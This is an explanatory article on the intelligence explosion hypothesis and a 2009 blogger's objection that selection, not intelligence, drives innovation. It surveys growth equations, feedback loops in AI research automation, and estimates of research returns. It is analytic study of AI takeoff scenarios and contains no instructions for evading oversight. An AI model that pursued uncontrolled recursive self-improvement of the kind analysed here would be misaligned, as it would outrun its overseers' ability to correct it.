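# The intelligence explosion and the objection that intelligence is not the main driver of innovation

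## The argument, the objection and the terms they use

The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that machines able to design better machines would set off rapidly accelerating growth in machine intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good proposed it in 1965, and it is the best known of several ideas called the "technological singularity". It assumes that technology comes from minds, so better minds would invent more of it, including still better minds. A rival view holds that most design, in nature and in the economy, comes from processes that try many variants and keep what works. On that view, a leap in machine intelligence might matter a good deal without making progress explode. A short 2007 essay and two blog posts from February 2009 are among the plainest statements of the two positions.

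Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI and its risks, wrote an essay that sorts discussion of the "singularity" into three schools and gives each a core claim and a strong claim. He wrote it because it annoyed him that people mixed several theses together under that word. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2007), first posted the essay on 30 September 2007.

- *Accelerating change*, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Core claim: technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Strong claim: the change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so that forecasters can date new technologies, AI included, with fair precision.
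- *Event horizon*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Core claim: technology will soon improve on human intelligence itself, and the resulting future will differ in kind from anything before it. Strong claim: nobody can predict that future at all, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do takes a mind at least as good.
- *Intelligence explosion*, after Good, with Yudkowsky himself as a second advocate. The core claim begins: "Intelligence has always been the source of technology."

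Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the event horizon thesis, under which such a forecast is impossible, and the intelligence explosion thesis, under which progress would rise above the trend. The third thesis makes the following core and strong claims.

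1. Intelligence is the source of technology.
2. Technology can improve intelligence, and can eventually produce minds smarter than the smartest humans.
3. Smarter minds would be better at improving intelligence than the minds before them.
4. Each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.
5. Therefore intelligence would climb rapidly to far beyond the human level before physical limits stopped it.

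Premises 1 to 3 imply a feedback loop, but such a loop can still die out. Premise 4 makes it explosive. Yudkowsky took the premise from nuclear fission, where a chain reaction dies out or runs away depending on how many further fissions each one sets off. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others on average, the first leads to a total of ten, itself included, and the process stops. At an average of 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements, and the next round contains more still.

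The reply came out of a small dispute among enthusiasts in early 2009, after Kurzweil's plan for a "Singularity University" drew a backlash. Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger, used Yudkowsky's three schools to explain that he stood closer to the second and third than to Kurzweil's. Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism* quotes him at length. Anissimov held that creating superintelligence would have a huge impact whether the rest of technology was speeding up, slowing down or standing still. He thought a technology mattered to humanity's future largely insofar as it helped bring about superintelligence and helped make it friendly or unfriendly, and he called the rest "just decoration."

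A blogger who went by TJ answered him twice. *What I think of the three kinds of technological singularity* (2009), posted on 11 February, discussed the schools in turn. *Explaining intelligence* (2009), posted on 18 February, was a tidied version of a comment that TJ had left on the blog of the science-fiction novelist Ken MacLeod (2009). The posts are not influential, but they are a clear early statement of the objection, and they directly deny the first premise of the explosion argument: "intelligence is not the main driver of innovation". TJ was little known, and was applying to universities and working in a second-hand bookshop at the time. TJ acknowledged debts to Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats the economy as an evolving system, to Nassim Nicholas Taleb on tinkering, and to the essayist Kevin Kelly on the limits of pure thought.

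1. Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it has produced an enormous wealth of designs, human intelligence among them.
2. Human technology grows in much the same way. People try many products, companies and experiments, most fail, and the better ones spread.
3. Therefore intelligence is not the main driver of innovation.
4. If something is not the main driver of innovation, a great increase in it need not make innovation explode.
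5. Therefore smarter-than-human AI need not bring an intelligence explosion.

TJ never wrote down premise 4, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The posts give several examples for premise 2. In TJ's account, the iPhone came from a long series of small trial-and-error developments across many fields and owed little to a flash of genius in Steve Jobs. Companies do not breed, and people plan new ones, but the market then lets the better plans grow at the expense of the rest. In science, TJ thought the part that relies wholly on pure cognition (Newton's laws of motion, Einstein's relativity) was small compared with the part that needed long observation, like Darwin's theory, or experiments, like Faraday's law of induction.

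TJ found accelerating change the most convincing of the three schools, and at the end of the second post expected technological change to keep accelerating in certain areas, as it has for almost two centuries. TJ also asked why we shouldn't "cut out the AI" and go straight to innovation by evolution, which already happens in markets, instead of waiting for a superhuman mind. A reader of MacLeod's blog replied that evolution has produced only one species with human-level intelligence and a great many less intelligent ones that kill humans, and wondered whether this was a model to adopt.

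TJ presents Anissimov as believing that a superhuman intelligence would solve all our scientific problems, and that intelligence is the "only contributory factor" in innovation. Neither belief appears in the passage in Futurismic. TJ puts the first in quotation marks, but it reads like his own paraphrase, and the second is his inference. The passage is a claim about how much superintelligence would matter, and it doesn't cover where past inventions came from.

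### Terms

A *technological singularity* is a hypothesised period in which technological change outruns human control or prediction. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three senses of the term: a loose one (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a very strict one (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and a moderate one, which he adopts, meaning an intelligence explosion of Good's kind. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also use both terms for the same chain of events. Keeping the terms separate is less confusing, because TJ accepted one kind of singularity and rejected the other.

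*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. Some people expect this process to lead to an *intelligence explosion*, but the process could also run slowly or stall. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Takeoffs can differ in their speed and in the number of actors who share in them. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2009) contrasts an "abrupt and singular" transition with a "more gradual and multi-polar" one.

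*Intelligence* is harder to define, and a careless definition can settle the dispute by accident. Bostrom uses the word for all the cognitive capacities together, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. TJ, in a post of 7 February, took it to mean having a highly accurate model of the world, of oneself and of one's fellows. A definition that suits both sides is the ability to find good solutions to many kinds of problem by modelling and foresight, with few trials. Requiring few trials excludes natural selection, which would otherwise count as intelligent and deprive the objection of its best example. The definition still allows some trials because, if only armchair deduction counted as intelligence, every experiment ever run would be evidence against intelligence and the objection would succeed without any argument.

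A *selection process* is any process that produces variants, keeps those that do better and builds on them, whether or not anyone understands why they do better. For example, a family's biscuit recipe may change over the years. Someone runs out of butter or leaves a tray in too long, and the family repeats the versions that get eaten fastest. After twenty years the biscuits are very good, but nobody can explain why the recipe works. The *evaluator* is whatever determines which variants stay. Here it is how fast the biscuits get eaten; elsewhere it may be a laboratory test, a computer program or sales figures.

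*Foresight* is the use of a model to reject or choose variants before anyone tries them. For example, a person who measures the stairwell before buying a sofa can rule out the sofas that won't fit without carrying any of them upstairs. This reduces the number of trials, though the person still has to try the chosen sofa, which may be uncomfortable.

Most invention combines foresight and selection, which makes it hard to credit to either one. Bostrom counts scientific journals, peer review and the patent system among the ways humanity improves its *collective intelligence*. In *On The Origin of Wealth* (2009), TJ instead treats science as a form of selection: the scientific method and free markets work because they generate many ideas, test each one, and then copy and recombine the winners. Both descriptions fit, because a laboratory uses foresight when it thinks hard about which ten experiments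 to run and selection when it keeps the one that worked.

*Invention* is the making of a new idea or device, while *innovation* also includes getting it to work, making it cheap and bringing it into wide use. For example, one can argue that a few people had the idea for the iPhone and that thousands of rounds of trial and error turned it into a device that millions could buy. A *collective brain* is a population of people whose copying, exchange and specialisation produce inventions that no member could produce alone. This concept makes it harder to separate the role of intelligence from that of other causes, because every member may be intelligent even though none of them understands the whole.

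The remaining terms concern pace. The *fishing-out effect* is the tendency for improvements to become harder to find as people use up the easier ones. A *bottleneck* is a slow input to progress, such as experiments or computing power, that limits the overall pace however fast the other inputs become. *Generation time* is the length of one full round of improvement, from an AI system to the successor it helped to build.

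### Four meanings of "main driver"

TJ's phrase can mean at least four things: that intelligence is necessary for innovation, that it is sufficient, that it accounts for most of the innovation so far, or that more of it would speed innovation up. All four claims appear in the texts of the period, sometimes within a paragraph of each other, and evidence about one may not be evidence about another.

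**Necessity.** In the comment on MacLeod's blog, TJ wrote that intelligence is not "the key requirement for innovation in design", and natural selection is a direct counterexample to the idea that design always requires a designer. This is compatible with Bostrom's statement that every technological invention and scientific theory has passed through the human intellect, because TJ was writing about design in general and Bostrom about what humans have made. The explosion argument requires intelligence to be an effective way to improve AI, but not the only way, so the loop would still work if blind search could improve AI too. The objection's first step is to deny that intelligence is necessary for innovation, but this establishes only premise 1.

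**Sufficiency** is the belief that a good enough mind could solve our problems by thinking about them. TJ attributed it to Anissimov, and Kelly had already mocked it as "thinkism" in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). The argument for an explosion needs only a weaker claim, that the machines and their owners can get enough of whatever else the loop consumes (chips, electricity, experiments, time) quickly enough that it does not become a bottleneck early on. To succeed here, the objection therefore only has to show that some other input is slow and that intelligence cannot speed it up.

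The most natural reading of "main driver" is a large **share of past innovation**, and this is the reading that TJ's remarks about Faraday and the iPhone support. It is also the hardest to make precise. When a result needs two inputs at once, there may be no fact about which contributed more, just as there is no fact about whether a field's length or its width contributes more to its area. Even with a sensible way of dividing the credit, an input's past share is a poor guide to what adding more of it would do. Even if rain accounts for most of the wheat ever grown, fertiliser may double this year's crop, though it would do nothing in a drought. The explosion argument doesn't require intelligence to have had any particular share, although Yudkowsky's "always been the source" sounds like a claim that it had a large one. TJ's version of the objection requires the share to be small, and also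 needs premise 4 to extend the conclusion from the past to the future.

**Effect of more intelligence.** Bostrom calls human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. If he is right, adding brain power speeds up that development. The explosion argument needs a stronger claim, that more intelligence speeds up work on intelligence in particular, and by enough to keep premise 4 true round after round despite the fishing-out effect. TJ did not deny outright that more intelligence speeds up development. The post of 11 February accepts that smarter-than-human AI would be a huge aid to understanding the mind and may help to accelerate technology, as "one part of the general acceleration". Both sides therefore expect more intelligence to speed up progress, and the objection has to dispute by how much.

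Defenders of the objection can argue against an intelligence explosion in two ways. They can argue that each improvement would trigger fewer than one further improvement on average, so the process would die out. Or they can accept the chain reaction but argue that generation time stays long because each round has to wait for factories, experiments or customers. If each improvement triggers 1.1 more, the number of improvements per round doubles about every seven rounds. That takes less than two months if a round lasts a week, but about seven years if a round lasts a year, which is roughly the pace of a healthy industry.

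## The case for an intelligence explosion

Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make."

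The first step is hard to dispute, because a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. But the argument leaves open how much better the second machine would be than the first, and how long it would take to build. The argument also starts from a more capable machine than it needs. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), thinks an AI far less capable than Good's machine could start the process.

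Chalmers turned the argument into three premises. There will be human-level AI. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human. If that happens, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He adds "absent defeaters" to each premise, to allow for wars, bans and other obstacles. The last premise rests on his *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, a machine 10% more intelligent than its makers can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. At that rate, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations.

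Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their abilities relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) makes two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his case can't show that the thesis keeps holding through many rounds of improvement. The comparison also conflates intelligence with skill at design, and some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both objections are fair. However, an explosion requires the thesis to hold only for long enough, not forever, and one example from the 1930s and 1940s is poor evidence for or against that.

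### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky treats the intelligence explosion as a problem of investment. A mind can work on making better minds, by getting more or faster hardware or by finding better algorithms. He calls the resulting gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and asks whether they are large enough to sustain another round of improvement.

He returns to nuclear fission to show why the speed of reinvestment matters as well as its size. In the first human-made chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round, and the reactor's output doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, and without them the average would have been below one. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give an average of 1.0006, the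 output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky describes three possible futures for AI, depending on the returns from using its intelligence to improve itself. If returns are too low, each round of improvement yields less than the last and progress stalls. If they are slightly above break-even, AI adds to growth gradually, much as clever people have added to the world economy. If they are well above break-even and an AI can reinvest quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, the result is an intelligence explosion.

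His main evidence for high returns is the evolutionary step from apes to humans. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he doubts that size explains much of the difference. Selection can change organ size quickly, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, our ancestors would probably have become human much sooner. Most of the gain must have come from better brain design, which natural selection found through random mutation and recombination, without foresight. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the one before, the later steps should have taken far longer. As far as anyone can tell from the fossils, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

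Yudkowsky then argues that progress that was steady under natural selection would accelerate in a self-improving AI, because the AI would search for its own improvements. Selection acted on hominid brains from outside, and a smarter brain did not speed up the search for the next mutation. He expects most self-improving systems either to stall, because they are too weak to find improvements that matter, or to break through into fast growth, with only a narrow range in between.

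TJ argues that the success of natural selection shows that design doesn't need intelligence. Yudkowsky instead concludes from the same fact that improvements to intelligence can't be very hard to find, since even a blind process kept finding them, and that intelligent researchers should find them faster.

The evidence from hominid evolution is thin, and Yudkowsky raises most of the problems himself. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over hominid history, which could hide diminishing returns, just as a firm that hires more staff each year can keep up its output while each worker produces less. We could also only find ourselves on a planet where evolution had produced human-level intelligence. And he thinks the difficulty of improving AI by engineering almost certainly follows a different curve from that of improving brains by mutation. At best, the fossil record makes it less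 likely that intelligence reaches a limit just above the human level. He adds that human brains don't look close to any such limit, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and low-level algorithms, whereas farming, science and computers left people with the same neurons and low-level algorithms as before. This is his reply to the objection that people have reinvested their inventions for centuries without economic growth exploding.

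Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who believe in the explosion. He defines the hypothesis as the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours, and he thinks a claim that extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Yudkowsky argues that the opposite view needs defending too, because anyone who rules out an explosion must believe that returns on AI research are low. This argument works well against someone who treats "no explosion" as the default, but less well against Thorstad, who gives specific reasons to expect low returns. Whether those reasons are good enough is a quantitative question, and answering it requires an equation.

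### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of recursive self-improvement come down to one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how the rate changes as A grows. Doubling A multiplies the rate by 2^r.

If r is 1, the rate doubles whenever A doubles, so A grows by the same percentage every year. This is exponential growth. If r is below 1, A keeps rising but the yearly percentage falls. If r is above 1, the yearly percentage rises, and A reaches infinity on a definite date. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, called a *vertical asymptote*, and never crosses it. Mathematicians call this a singularity, which is one source of the popular term.

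Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table gives an example in which the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings multiply A by 1,024.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 78 months | about 363 months |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | 6.4 months | about 90 months |

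The two cases look alike at first. The r = 0.7 case reaches its second doubling less than four months after the r = 1.1 case does, but it reaches its tenth nearly 23 years later. At r = 1.1, the infinitely many doublings after the tenth all fit into the next 7.5 years, so the asymptote comes about 15 years after the start.

The starting pace matters as well as r. Suppose AI systems take over the research and cut the first doubling from 12 months to one. Even at r = 0.7, where progress keeps slowing, the ten doublings then take about 30 months, a third of the time they take at r = 1.1 with a 12-month first doubling. A process that meets the mathematical definition of fizzling could therefore still transform the world before it runs out.

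### Where r comes from

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how to get r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe research in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's equation, A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is the return to more research labour. It is at most 1, and usually lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder each advance makes the next, which is known as the fishing-out effect. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. Jones attributes the steady growth of the past to exponential growth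 in the number of researchers.

Now let AI systems do the research. Suppose they are already as good at it as people are, and let A stand for their efficiency, meaning how much research they get done with a given amount of computing power. Total research labour is then the computing power C times the efficiency, or L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

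If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant and can play the part of k. What remains is the growth equation, with

r = 1 + λ − β

So r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Doubling the efficiency of the AI systems doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but it also uses up easy ideas, which slows percentage growth by a factor of 2^β. If λ is 0.6, progress accelerates when β is 0.5 (r = 1.1) and slows when β is 0.9 (r = 0.7).

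Jones's equation already includes the fishing-out effect, one of Thorstad's main objections. Thorstad points out that American regulators approved over forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. In semiconductors, a unit of research achieved one-eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971. He adds, correctly, that machines can't escape this effect by being better researchers, because the remaining discoveries are harder to find whoever looks for them. But this evidence shows only that β is above zero, and to rule out an explosion he has to show that β is larger than λ.

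The semiconductor case suggests the reverse. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, held across those 43 years, so chips went through about 21 doublings. If research became 18 times less productive while progress kept its pace, effort must have grown about 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistor count. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, report the same ratio for computing power per dollar, though they expect a lower one if they count only the thinking that went into chips and not the capital. People did the research, and doubling the speed of chips doesn't double the number of people, so chip progress never became explosive.

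Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than fast-growing quantities such as computing power. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, and similar gains in Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. Ord points out that this depends on the scale. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. Chess programs have improved exponentially on that measure, and neither scale is obviously the right one. Thorstad can fairly reply that anyone who prefers the more basic measure should explain what a thousandfold rise on it would let a machine do.

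Using efficiency as A avoids this problem, since a twofold rise means that the same computers do twice as much research. But Ord admits that the equation then describes what he calls a "labour explosion", with ever more researchers who never get any smarter, rather than an *intelligence* explosion. He thinks this is something of a lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

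### Growth without an asymptote

In the growth equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in an asymptote. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation and needn't be true of AI. If dA/dt equals A log A, for example, A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite on every date. This could happen if AI researchers helped one another slightly, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. Among smooth equations, such cases fall in only a narrow band between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote.

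The band becomes much wider once Ord accounts for the time it takes to build each new AI system. In the smooth equation, every improvement feeds back into research at once. In reality, people or machines have to design, train and deploy a new system before it can do any research, so capability rises in steps. If every step takes at least some minimum time, however short, only finitely many steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity by that date, no matter how fast the steps grow.

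An asymptote therefore requires the generation time to approach zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the chips they were improving. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If the generations instead took 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their lengths would also approach zero, but the total time would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote.

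The size of each improvement matters surprisingly little here. If generation times shrink fast enough, adding the same fixed amount each time is enough to reach infinity in a finite time. If they don't, no improvement is large enough. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some changes, such as better tools and instructions around an existing model, might take seconds, but they improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research and would soon run out.

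He describes a more plausible path in phases. Progress starts at its human pace. As AI systems do more of the research, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time stops falling, growth settles into a very fast exponential, then levels off as A nears some ceiling.

Even so, the process could be fast and dangerous. Suppose A grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next, and so on. Ord's formula for this pattern gives a rise of over a thousandfold within a year, without an asymptote. He also notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress every year. Thorstad's strongest criticisms are of growth to infinity, so they don't apply to either case.

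### Three feedback loops

How short a generation can get depends on what the AI systems are improving. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops. In the *software loop*, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind the next AI. In the *chip-technology loop*, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the *chip-production loop*, AI and robots build more chips and the factories and mines needed to make them. Davidson and colleagues call their numbers very rough.

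| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for growth before physical limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | about three months to train a new model, less for changes after training | about 50% | about a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | many months to fit out factories and print new chips | about 65% | about a millionfold |
| Chip production | years to build a factory | about 80% | about a hundred-thousandfold, using energy on Earth |

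The last column is in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently the software uses it. The odds refer to progress after AI has taken over the work in question and do not account for regulation, war and other human obstacles.

The loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest. Doubling the number of robots that can build robots and factories doubles their output, almost by definition, but each round takes years. The returns to software research are much less certain, but its rounds are short and need no new buildings. The authors expect AI to take over software work first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies have the data on their own work. If software alone didn't sustain an explosion, the other loops could still contribute later. The authors put the chance that progress accelerates at about 75% with software and chip technology,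 and about 90% with all three loops.

An objector who proves that software research has returns below break-even has therefore ruled out the most sudden kind of explosion, but perhaps not the others. Progress might then begin at roughly the pace of the early 2020s and speed up over many years, as in one of the authors' scenarios. Most of Thorstad's examples of physical limits concern chips, which overheat as they get denser and whose transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. Those limits apply to the two hardware loops and hardly at all to software.

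Any such feedback loop must eventually end. The trillionfold figure for software is very uncertain, and Ord lists several ceilings that might come sooner, such as the limits of neural networks or a lack of training data on subjects that people seldom write about. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold rise in effective compute has recently produced an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On their estimate, software alone has room for about four more such advances, which could take AI far beyond today's systems.

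### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers who try to measure the software loop usually estimate λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Many also call this ratio r, which is confusing because it isn't the exponent in the growth equation. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when the ratio does, but their values can differ. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 give an exponent of 1.1 and a ratio of 1.2. Below, "the ratio" means λ/β.

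Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, conclude that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, look at several kinds of AI software and find much of the probability above 1, but their ranges are too wide to rule out lower values. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists these estimates alongside his own and those of Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025).

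| Estimate | Field | Central value of the ratio | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

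Most of the central values are above 1, though most of the ranges include 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, take Ho and Whitfill's central values, 1.2 to 1.9, as evidence that diminishing returns wouldn't prevent an explosion. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about a year and a half if the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. Both conditions are demanding, and Chan and colleagues say that the data are limited and the models stylised.

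Tadepalli's estimate is the newest, and his method shows how sensitive these estimates are to measurement error. He divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The computing power needed for a given result on a fixed set of tasks has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and research staff at the leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio is therefore barely above 1. A modest error in either rate could put it below 1, and measurements of efficiency differ by a factor of about ten.

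Tadepalli adds a second condition, which addresses Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks. Thorstad observes that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. In Tadepalli's model, AI systems can do only some research tasks, and people must do the rest. Making the AI systems more efficient doesn't help for long if people are still slow at their share, nor does automating more tasks if the same number of AI workers has to cover them all. An explosion therefore requires efficiency and the range of automated tasks to grow fast enough together, but people can still do some of the work. The model leaves out other bottlenecks, such as computing power for experiments.

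The condition on automated tasks looks easier to meet. The equivalent ratio for it is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is more likely to be the constraint. When Tadepalli drew all his inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose as well as the evidence. The share of cases that produced an explosion rose from zero in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

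In the earlier example, with a first doubling of 12 months and an illustrative β of 0.3, Tadepalli's central value gives ten doublings in about 112 months. The top of his range gives about 42 months and the bottom about 212. Better data on efficiency would narrow this range, but Ord doubts that measurement alone can settle the question. Returns over a limited period can't prove what later returns will be, and close to the threshold a small error changes the forecast completely. His objection supports Thorstad's complaint that early successes in computing don't show that growth will last, but it also means that a ratio below 1 today doesn't prove an explosion can't happen.

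## The case that selection makes designs without intelligence

The growth equation models progress as the output of researchers. People who think designs come mainly from trial and selection reply that this gives researchers too much credit. Their first example is the living world, which is full of good designs that nobody thought of.

### How natural selection builds an organ

Natural selection needs three conditions, which the American Institute for Economic Research lists in an essay comparing evolution with markets. Offspring roughly inherit their parents' traits, traits vary within the population, and traits affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Wherever all three hold, some traits become more common. For example, if carriers of a new variant leave 1% more offspring than everyone else, the variant will spread from one individual in 10,000 to all but one in 10,000 in about 1,850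 generations, unless bad luck wipes it out early. It spreads even if nobody notices that it is better.

A complex organ needs many such changes, one after another. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin took the eye as a hard case for his theory. He argued that natural selection could produce an eye if a series of small steps led to it, each useful to the animal that had it. Biologists have since worked out a plausible series of steps.

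1. Some skin cells contain a pigment that reacts to light. The animal can tell day from night and can react to a predator's shadow.
2. The patch of cells sinks into a shallow cup. The rim now shades part of the cup, and which part depends on where the light comes from, so the animal can sense direction. Limpets have eyes of this kind.
3. The cup deepens and its opening narrows until it works like a pinhole camera and forms a dim image, as in the nautilus.
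4. Clear tissue covers the opening and keeps dirt out. If the tissue is a little thicker in the middle, it bends the light and sharpens the image, which is the beginning of a lens.

At every stage, the offspring's eyes differ slightly in the depth of the cup or the width of the opening. Those that see better leave more offspring, and the next round of variation starts from their eyes. This is how selection can produce something so improbable. Suppose an organ needs 20 features, and each has a one in ten chance of arising by accident. Getting all 20 at once would take about 10^20 tries on average. If selection keeps each feature when it appears, each takes about ten tries, or 200 in total. But this requires each feature to be useful before the next one arrives, so natural selection can't reach a better design if every route to it leads through worse ones.

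The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the result "competence without comprehension". An eye focuses light well, although the animal knows no optics and the eye evolved without anyone understanding optics. Dennett thought the same about minds. Nerve cells understand nothing, so comprehension must come from many competent, uncomprehending parts working together. On this view, the explosion argument's first premise reverses the historical order, because life produced designs for more than three billion years before anyone understood any of them, and intelligence is one of the later designs.

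*The Selfish Machine* follows the biologist Richard Dawkins in calling natural selection the only known natural mechanism that can produce functional complexity. If that is right, every designer either evolved or owes its existence to something that did. That would explain where the first designers came from, but a designer may still be much better at design than the process that produced it.

### Trial and error in thought

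In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that thinking is itself a kind of trial and error. He held that all new knowledge comes from *blind variation and selective retention*, which means producing variants without knowing which will work and keeping those that do. If he was right, people who think before they invent are still using a process like natural selection.

A blind search can be methodical rather than random, as when someone tries twelve keys in an unfamiliar lock from left to right. In thought, the variants are ideas, and people test them against what they remember about the world. For example, a host planning the seating for a dinner tries several arrangements in her head and drops the one that puts a divorced couple side by side, correcting the error before any guest has sat down. Campbell counted this foresight as another form of selection.

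One objection is that the host wasn't blind, since she knew about the divorce. *The Principle of Blind Variation* replies with an argument it credits to Campbell's 1974 work. People's expectations about what will work come from remembering the successes and failures of earlier trial and error. The host may have learned her lesson at a previous dinner. Tracing this back far enough leads to unguided trials, including the mutations that gave animals the ability to learn.

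Psychologists have argued about the theory for more than half a century. Dean Keith Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suspects that they can't agree because neither side properly defined "creativity" and "blindness". He describes each idea by how likely the person was to think of it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the person already knew about its usefulness. This makes blindness a matter of degree. Simonton concludes that more creative ideas are blinder. This makes sense because an inventor discovers little by trying an idea they already know will work.

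If trials can be more or less blind, though, Campbell's theory is compatible with an intelligence explosion. When earlier trials make later ones less blind, a searcher who knows more, or who makes better use of the same knowledge, needs fewer trials. Someone who recognises the maker's name on the lock might have to try only two of the twelve keys. The theory counts against the belief that a mind could solve our problems by thought alone, without anyone ever having tried anything. But it places no limit on how quickly a well-informed searcher can learn, and a machine could run mental trials much faster than a person.

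### Competition as a way of finding things out

In a 1968 lecture in Kiel, published in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason for preferring trial to planning. He observed that people hold contests only when they don't know who will win. If someone already knew what customers wanted and who could make it most cheaply, competition would be a wasteful way to run an economy. Hayek thought that economists who assumed this knowledge in their models had left out the purpose of competition, which is to discover it.

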